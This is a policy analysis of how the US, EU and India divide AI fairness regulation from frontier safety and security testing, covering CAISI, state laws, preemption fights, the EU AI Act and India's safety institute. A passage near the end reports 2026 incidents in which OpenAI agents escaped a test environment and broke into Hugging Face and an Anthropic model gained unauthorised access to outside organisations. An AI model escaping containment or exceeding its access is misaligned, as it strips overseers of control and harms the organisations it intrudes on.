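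The FTC changed less, because most of its AI cases concern deception. In April 2025, under its new Republican chairman, it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when testing had found 53 per cent. That September it began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. Federal agencies still deal with some present harms, but they no longer give much help to rejected applicants whose only evidence of discrimination is statistical.

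She can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him more than 100 times, is relying on disparate impact in an age discrimination case. In May 2025, a federal judge let him seek to represent other applicants aged 40 and over. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting his case a year earlier.

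But private cases are a poor substitute for a regulator. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while a private claimant usually has to file a lawsuit and survive the first attempts to dismiss it before getting them.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The AI Safety Institute also came under pressure early in 2025. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, and in March NIST sent a new research agreement to members of the consortium of outside organisations that helped the institute with its work. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (Knight, 2025) reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had dropped a passage encouraging them to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models.

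In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports safety work, praised the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

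The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. According to The National, NIST said the change reflected new goals, including AI innovation and adoption, although the group would continue some of its earlier work.

#### Two directors and a pause in publication

CAISI's most serious troubles began in April 2026, when the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November.

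It is unclear why Fall left. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna says that Fall resigned but also cites reports that the White House ousted him (Khanna, 2026).

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Despite the pause, NIST published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on its website in July. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

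Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing a different kind of finding, about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. But Trump's own AI Action Plan had asked for those evaluations, which suggests that officials were not simply suppressing work they disliked politically.

Budd (2026), the Republican senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again, argued that companies could use CAISI's public findings to avoid unsafe Chinese models and that outside researchers could build on its methods. Secrecy makes more sense for a test that shows exactly how to attack a power grid than for a comparison of two models' general abilities.

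#### The June 2026 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order behind the pause, provides for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

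NIST has only a consulting role in designing this process, and the order does not mention CAISI. The order also rules out using the process to require licences for new models. Because the threshold depends on cyber abilities, a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking could fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety towards AI security.

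CBS News reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. By then, the original reason for pausing CAISI's reports, that officials were still carrying out the order, had become less convincing.

#### Closer to the White House

CAISI continued to test models during these months, but its results seem to have had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on its abilities, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety work, so the publication has some interest in a stronger CAISI.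 Its account credits CAISI's staff with technical skill.

In September Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated purpose barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact for testing and research.

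CAISSI's management changed more than its mission. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

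Critics told ABC News that officials might now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because presidential advisers may pay more attention to a centre that reports directly to them, but the centre may no longer be free to contradict them.

### Whether the testing centre gained

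After federal agencies dropped much of their fairness work in 2025, the testing centre gained some new tasks and kept its technical staff at work, but it lost two directors, most of its public voice and its distance from the White House. It also remained small, with a modest budget. If fairness work and safety testing compete for a fixed amount of political support, the centre should have done better.

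The earlier years don't fit the fixed-pool idea either. Under Biden, the civil rights agencies took on AI cases while NIST built the AI Safety Institute. The two agendas advanced together and later both suffered setbacks, as one would expect if the president's general attitude to AI oversight mattered more than competition between the agendas.

NIST's research agreement of March 2025 is good evidence for this explanation because officials removed both fairness and safety from it, evidently seeing them as parts of the previous administration's programme. But hostility to Biden's policies does not explain everything that followed. An administration that simply wanted to leave AI companies alone would not have restricted Anthropic's models or asked the NSA to decide which systems were dangerous.

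Growing concern about cyberattacks explains the events of 2026 better. As models became better at hacking, officials had more reason to involve intelligence agencies and keep results secret. If this explanation is right, testing for catastrophic risk may have grown, but at the NSA rather than at CAISI. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the benchmarking process is classified. The gain would still be narrow, because the June order covers cyber abilities but not whether a model might resist human control.

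The administration's quarrel with Anthropic was probably a third cause of Burns's removal, and it would have hurt him regardless of what the EEOC was doing about hiring software.

The one real difference in how the two agendas have fared is that security testing has more support in Congress than fairness enforcement does. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to put CAISI on a legal footing, with a higher spending limit than its current budget. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Disparate impact has no comparable support among Republicans. However, the committee vote does not make the bill law, and nothing in the record suggests that members backed CAISI because the EEOC was doing less.

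This test is limited because critics of safety institutes mostly fear the reverse effect, that attention to catastrophe harms fairness work. The American events cannot rule out that Congress would have paid more attention to hiring software in 2023 without the excitement over frontier models.

### Colorado's law and the frontier laws

States have more freedom than federal agencies to continue with fairness work, and Colorado went furthest. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required both developers and the businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer that used AI to rank applicants would have had to assess the tool's effects every year, tell applicants about it, explain rejections and, where feasible, let applicants appeal to a human.

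None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge ruled, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

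Laws on frontier models have done better. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and all three also have rules against discrimination by AI, at least in employment.

| State | Law on frontier models | Rule on AI discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026: large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; whistleblowers have legal protection | Civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025: employers answer for discriminatory effects of automated tools and keep records for four years |
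| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027: large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | New York City law, enforced since July 2023: employers must have an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools every year and publish a summary |
| Illinois | SB 315, in force from January 2027: adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Human Rights Act amendment, in force since January 2026: employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use it |

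Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also has a discrimination rule that covers effects as well as intentions, so a woman whom a hiring tool ranks too low can still complain to a state regulator using evidence of the tool's effects, which federal investigators now set aside.

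None of the three states had to give up fairness rules to pass a frontier law. California and Illinois adopted their discrimination rules first, and New York City's rule is older than both. This is more evidence against the idea that political attention is fixed, though it comes from only three large Democratic-leaning states with strong civil rights agencies.

The laws also differ in how well they work. New York City depends largely on complaints to find employers who skip their bias audits. In December 2025, state auditors reported that they had found at least 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found only one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to so few developers that a regulator can at least see who has published a safety framework.

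The number of organizations covered helps explain why Colorado's law failed. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can easily afford lawyers and safety staff. Colorado's law would have covered banks, landlords, hospitals and employers, many of which bought their software. Those buyers had to worry about the cost of assessing tools whose workings they could not see.

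Federal hostility was another cause. In December 2025 the administration singled out Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to give false answers, and the Justice Department later went to court over it. California also had civil rights rules on automated hiring, but it kept them. Those rules mostly explain how existing discrimination law applies to software, so they gave opponents less to object to than Colorado's law, which created a new system of duties.

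Politicians have resisted some safety laws. California's governor vetoed a stronger frontier bill in 2024, and New York's governor insisted on weakening the RAISE Act before she signed it. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law caps that fine at $1 million. In both ethics and safety, disclosure requirements have passed most easily, while measures that would restrict a product or dictate a result have struggled.

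### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but the main attempts so far have come from the executive branch.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In principle the order threatens frontier laws as much as discrimination laws, but the Justice Department chose Colorado, which has a discrimination law, as an early target.

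In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the FTC said that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. It reasoned that a state might force a company to change an accurate AI answer to avoid unequal results, and so to deceive its customers. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

Even if the FTC had that authority, its argument would apply only to discrimination cases where an employer must give up accuracy to equalize selection rates. The argument is even less relevant to frontier laws such as SB 53, because a duty to report dangerous incidents does not require a model to produce false output.

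Congress has concentrated instead on state laws about AI development. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override these laws for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

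The draft combined this override with a stronger federal testing centre. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license independent organisations to audit frontier developers. Developers would have had to use a licensed auditor but not to follow its recommendations. This is the nearest American example of a direct exchange, in which a safety institute would grow while states lost power. However, states would mainly have lost power over developers, so much of the loss would have fallen on state safety laws. Most Democrats found the override too broad, and Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress. Linking the two proposals seems to have hurt the centre more than it helped.

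Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers related to transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children or states' own purchasing.

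| Federal proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Effect on state discrimination rules |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to legal challenge | Open to legal challenge; Colorado was an early target |
| FTC statement, proposed July 2026 | Little direct effect | Could weaken rules that require changes to accurate outputs |
| House draft, June 2026 | Would override rules on AI development for three years | More likely to survive where they regulate employers |
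| FRONTIER Act | Would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Would mostly survive as general law or rules for users |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stronger state laws would survive | Would mostly survive |

The president and the FTC have put the most pressure on fairness laws, while the FRONTIER Act would mainly affect safety laws. If either camp defended only its own state laws, it would face one of these threats alone. Shared opposition to preemption is probably the clearest practical reason for the two camps to work together in America, even if they never agree on which harms are worse.

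*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators on a separate Senate draft want a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, along with an override of state AI laws. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk might accept that trade, because no state frontier law gives officials the same power to stop a dangerous release. A campaigner against biased hiring would gain much less, unless the duty of care also covered discrimination or the final text left state civil rights rules in place.

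Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan has already proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's limit on states into a minimum standard. That change would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, but someone would have to decide which laws qualify. Illinois's annual audits might qualify easily if federal law required an audit every two years, but a state law requiring faster incident reports would be harder to compare with a federal law requiring more detailed ones.

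The promised exception for discrimination rules also depends on the meaning of "developer". An employer that buys a ranking tool and uses it unchanged is clearly a user. If the employer retrains the tool on its own hiring records, a court might also consider the employer a developer, and its lawyers could then argue that federal law shields it from a state's demand for a bias audit.

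## How the European Union divides the work

The European Union covers both agendas in a single law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act applies to hiring software that marks women down and to a frontier model that can break into a bank, but it assigns the two problems to different public bodies. In July 2026 the EU changed parts of that division through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

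### One law, four kinds of supervisor

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. A system is a product with a use, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

Article 88 gives the European Commission sole power over general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model must document it and inform the companies that build on it. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the Commission can designate other models.

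The AI Office deals with much the same dangers as AISI but has the powers of a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents (Article 91), run its own tests on a model (Article 92), require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

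National market surveillance authorities supervise particular uses of AI. Their name comes from product law, where similar bodies check toys and machines already on sale. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Companies that make systems for these uses must manage risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) and examine their data for bias (Article 10). An employer that uses such a system must follow the maker's instructions and have a competent person oversee it (Article 26).

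Equality bodies and data protection authorities continue to enforce their own laws, and Article 77 gives them access to records that companies keep under the AI Act. They could originally ask a company for these records directly, but since the Omnibus they ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the records from the company if it doesn't have them. They can still approach the company directly where other laws allow it. If the records are insufficient, Article 77(3) lets them ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system, so an equality body without its own laboratory can get a hiring tool tested.

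The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions under Article 74(9). If the European Commission used software to rank its job applicants, the Supervisor would check that software. The Supervisor can also fine an institution that breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

### Who would act for a rejected applicant

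Suppose an Irish employer buys a ranking tool from a European software company, which built it on an American developer's frontier model. The tool ranks women below men with similar records. Which authority is responsible for supervision depends on where the fault lies and who made each part.

| Source of the fault | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The employer's use, such as skipping the human check | The Irish market surveillance authority |
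| The software company's design | A national market surveillance authority |
| The model | The AI Office |
| A model and tool made by the same company | The AI Office for that company; the Irish authority for the employer |
| A tool built into a very large online platform | The AI Office for the platform; the Irish authority for the employer |

The Irish equality body could also pursue the employer under discrimination law in any of these cases.

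The fourth row follows from the new Article 75(1), which gives the AI Office sole responsibility for a system when one company, or two companies in the same group, made both the system and its model. The article makes exceptions for critical infrastructure, regulated products, courts, and systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide, but not for recruitment. If the developer of a frontier model sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would have to supervise both the model's hacking ability and the tool's treatment of women. The European Parliament and Council wanted more coherent supervision of companies that make both models and systems, and their change gave a body concerned with frontier models some of an ethics regulator's work.

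The simplest case is a fault in how the employer uses the tool. If the employer instructs it to favour people without career breaks, which penalises many mothers, the Irish authority can examine the instruction and order a correction without learning much about the model.

A fault in the model is harder to deal with. The software company may notice that scores change with an applicant's name but be unable to retrain another company's model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the software company needs, and the Omnibus helps a little because failure to do so can now lead to a fine. But the AI Office can act against the model's developer only for breaking a duty that applies to models. Bias against women breaks the Article 55 duties only if it counts as a systemic risk and the developer has failed to assess or reduce it.

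If both the model and the employer are at fault, the authorities need each other. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that cannot complete its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the employer pasted CVs into a general chatbot instead of buying a hiring tool, the two bodies would evaluate the chatbot together under Article 75(2).

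When the AI Office has sole responsibility for a tool, the Irish authority can send the office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will. If the request arrived on 1 March, the Irish authority might not learn the decision until July, and the employer could keep ranking applicants in the meantime. National authorities must also help the AI Office with inspections in their countries.

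These arrangements go further than Britain's, where AISI has no duty to share what it knows with a regulator. But most of them start when someone suspects a problem with a product in use. Article 75 does not require the AI Office to volunteer a warning if its own tests show that a model marks down women's CVs, so an equality body might still learn of the problem only from rejected applicants.

The Omnibus also deals with the conflict between collecting little personal data and checking for bias, which troubles British regulators. The new Article 4a lets employers, tool makers and model developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find or correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They cannot pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it afterwards. An Irish employer that found a racial gap could therefore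 report the result to the model's developer but not hand over the records behind it.

### Where discrimination went in the Code of Practice

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread to products built on the models. Discrimination could count as a systemic risk because it harms fundamental rights, but it is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a simple scoring tool can discriminate too.

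A Code of Practice turns this definition into a procedure. It is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to comply with the Act, and independent experts led the drafting over nine months. According to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, discrimination was among the risks that developers had to assess until the third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. That draft kept four compulsory risks:

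- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

All but the last are standard subjects for a safety institute.

Some of the AI Act's negotiators objected. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the commissioner responsible that making the assessment of rights risks voluntary "was never the intention". They argued that a model's abilities help determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk group, but that once it does, its developer must assess every serious risk it poses, including risks to rights. Campaigners sent their own joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which also raised concerns about images of child sexual abuse.

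The drafters replied in the draft that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines those laws and finds gaps in each. For example, the platform rules on assessing risks to rights apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's own rights protections mostly apply to systems. A system's maker has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so it may not have to address a bias deep in someone else's model.

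This reply to the drafters is weaker for hiring than for some other uses. A general chatbot may fall outside the high-risk rules, in which case the AI Act does not require anyone to check it for bias. A hiring tool is on the high-risk list, so its maker must at least check. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued more generally for testing the model as well. It compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a common standard instead of certifying every vehicle built around them. Testing the model would show whether it marks women down, but not whether an employer penalises career breaks.

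The final Code, published in July 2025 as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a compromise. A developer that signs it must list possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination and privacy. The developer then considers whether each risk is specific to frontier abilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. It should also take into account "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of risk. If it concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it must test the model for discrimination, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable.

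The four specified risks are exempt from this screening, so every signatory has to assess them in full. A developer can screen out discrimination by arguing that much weaker systems also discriminate, and the Code's wording would often support that argument.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act and signed the negotiators' letter, nevertheless said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. He added that developers had won "important concessions".

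The legal text partly supports each side. In their letter, the negotiators quote the definition's list of harms but leave out the phrase that ties the risk to frontier abilities. The experts who chaired the drafting call that phrase the core of the definition. But recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, which would be odd if the definition excluded them.

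The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research that could connect the two. In it, larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, yet could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias grows with ability, it is harder to dismiss as an old problem that frontier models inherit. But bias still isn't "specific" to frontier models, since smaller models share it, and the Code treats growth with ability only as a supporting consideration.

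The AI Office doesn't have to accept a developer's narrow reading. The European Parliament and Council noted in 2026 that codes of practice do not create a legal presumption that signatories comply with the Act, so the office could argue that a developer should have assessed discrimination. The drafting chairs, however, urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

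### Two timetables

Under the original Act, the AI Office's enforcement powers over models and the duties for hiring tools were both due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date only for the hiring-tool duties.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
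| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay for hiring tools is therefore 16 months, and for some tools it could last much longer. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could install a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

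Until then, a rejected applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but she doesn't benefit from the duties meant to produce evidence before anyone is harmed. Article 77 is also less useful, because it gives equality bodies access to records that makers of hiring tools don't yet have to keep.

The EU kept to its schedule for frontier models but postponed protection for job applicants, which looks like crowding out. The European Parliament and Council gave different reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. The two institutions argued that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much.

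Delays in finishing standards and setting up authorities explain the difference between the dates fairly well. Developers of general-purpose models had a Code to follow from July 2025 and an existing supervisor in Brussels. A company selling hiring software had no finished standards and, in many countries, no authority. The EU also postponed the rules that protect people from physical injury by AI in medical devices and other products, which a preference for safety over fairness would not explain.

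The Omnibus also addresses some present harms. Its ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect a year before the rules for hiring tools, and Article 4a makes bias easier to measure.

Industry pressure probably contributed, though the evidence concerns the Code more than the Omnibus. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that someone at a workshop on the third draft defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, criticises closed-door discussions with industry during the drafting. The Omnibus refers repeatedly to the burden on companies, which shows that their costs influenced legislators but not how much lobbying affected the dates.

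In *EU AI Act*, its response to the Code's first draft, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warned of a kind of crowding out. It predicted that the effort developers spent on more speculative dangers under the Code would leave risks with better evidence short of resources. Because the warning was about developers' effort, the delay to the high-risk rules neither confirms nor refutes it.

The weak form of the displacement complaint does fit these events. Drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory list but kept cyberattacks and loss of control. When legislators relaxed the timetable, they delayed the rules on discrimination but not those on the other two risks.

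### Countries without an authority

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 17 June, a Future of Life Institute tracker showed that nine countries had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to approve the organisations that certify products. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had named none.

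The unofficial *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* from Agent Liability EU (2026) lists Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta as finished or nearly finished by April. It puts Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain close behind, and France, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries still drafting laws or consulting. Some may have caught up since. Ireland had named about 15 authorities by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025), because it spread the work among existing bodies.

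By contrast, all 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights by the June count, which was easier because those bodies already existed. But under the Omnibus, their Article 77 requests now go through the market surveillance authority. In a country without one, an equality body that wants a hiring tool's records or a technical test has nobody to ask and must rely on its powers under other laws. The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court, but that would also take time.

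### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its new powers in response to security incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily shared documents, but the AI Office found them inadequate and asked the companies for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

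The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it might do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents attacked any EU-based organisations.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office can act on incidents that occurred during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

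The Code partly supports the Commission's position, because signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act or remove discrimination from its scope. If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over models in development, the stage at which these agents escaped. AISI can examine unreleased models, but only by invitation.

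The inquiries are also an early test of the claim that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. In this case, voluntary disclosure produced too little, and both companies replied once an office that could fine them asked. But their lawyers may have kept the replies as short as the law allows, so the exchange is weak evidence about access to unreleased models.

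## How India divides the work

India has assigned research on both fairness and security to one body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, and left enforcement to its existing regulators and a new data protection board. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) hosts the institute, writes rules for online platforms, recruits the data protection board's members and leads the groups that coordinate AI policy.

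### A network of universities and companies

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, announced the institute in January 2025. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that pays for computing power, datasets, Indian AI models and training. One of the mission's seven pillars, Safe and Trusted AI, funds research on responsible AI. The government's National e-Governance Division said the mission would "incubate" the institute on a "hub and spoke" model, with universities and companies taking up projects around a central hub (NeGD, 2025).

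IndiaAI, the division of MeitY that runs the mission, invited partners to apply between May and July 2025. Each partner would open its own "cell" and do the work the institute assigned. The institute's mandate is to develop tools and benchmarks, write guidelines for India, train people and prepare the country for more advanced AI. It has a very broad purpose, which is to protect Indians from "any harm from the use of AI".

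The institute was deliberately set up without a statute of its own or the power to punish anyone. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced much of the early Indian scepticism about safety institutes to the belief that they make rules. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, participants in a discussion of the institute's design agreed that it should not regulate, and some thought a clear division of roles would help it become a trusted adviser.

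It is unclear whether the institute exists yet. IndiaAI's 2025 invitation described it as already established, and the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as at work in March 2026. But a later government release, Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, said it "is being established". In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said more projects would follow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). India therefore seems to have a grant programme and a plan for a network, but not yet a finished institution.

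### What the 13 projects cover

The mission's 13 projects under Safe and Trusted AI are the best guide to what "safety" means in practice. By the time Vaishnaw announced the institute, the mission had chosen the first eight, which the Press Information Bureau lists, and had opened a second round. It received more than 400 proposals in that round and selected five, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The institute thus inherited most of this agenda.

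| Subject | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Synthetic data to correct biased datasets (IIT Roorkee); fairer medical algorithms (NIT Raipur); a fairness certificate for AI systems (IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center); gender bias in language models for farming (Digital Futures Lab and Karya) | 4 |
| Auditing | ParakhAI, a toolkit for involving citizens in audits (Civic Data Labs); Track-LLM, a framework for testing uses of language models (Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center) | 2 |
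| Privacy | Privacy-preserving machine learning that withstands attacks (IIT Delhi and partners); explainable, privacy-preserving analysis of crowds (DIAT Pune and Mindgraph) | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removal of selected material from open-source models (IIT Jodhpur) | 1 |
| Deepfakes | Saakshya (IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras); AI Vishleshak, which also detects forged signatures (IIT Mandi and a state forensic service); a real-time detector of fake voices (IIT Kharagpur) | 3 |
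| Security | Anvil, a tool for probing generative AI for weaknesses (Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad) | 1 |
| Severe risks | None | 0 |

India's balance is nearly the reverse of Britain's. Six of the 13 projects concern bias or auditing, and none examines whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Anvil is the closest to AISI's work, but it looks for weaknesses in AI models, while AISI's cyber tests measure how well a model can attack other systems. The unlearning project might eventually help remove dangerous knowledge from models, though its stated aim is more general.

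Some projects would be useful to a regulator. The fairness certificate, for example, involves assessing a system's risk of bias, choosing measures and then testing the system. The crowd project, however, is meant to interpret people's activity in crowded places for security, and software like that could itself become the subject of a privacy investigation.

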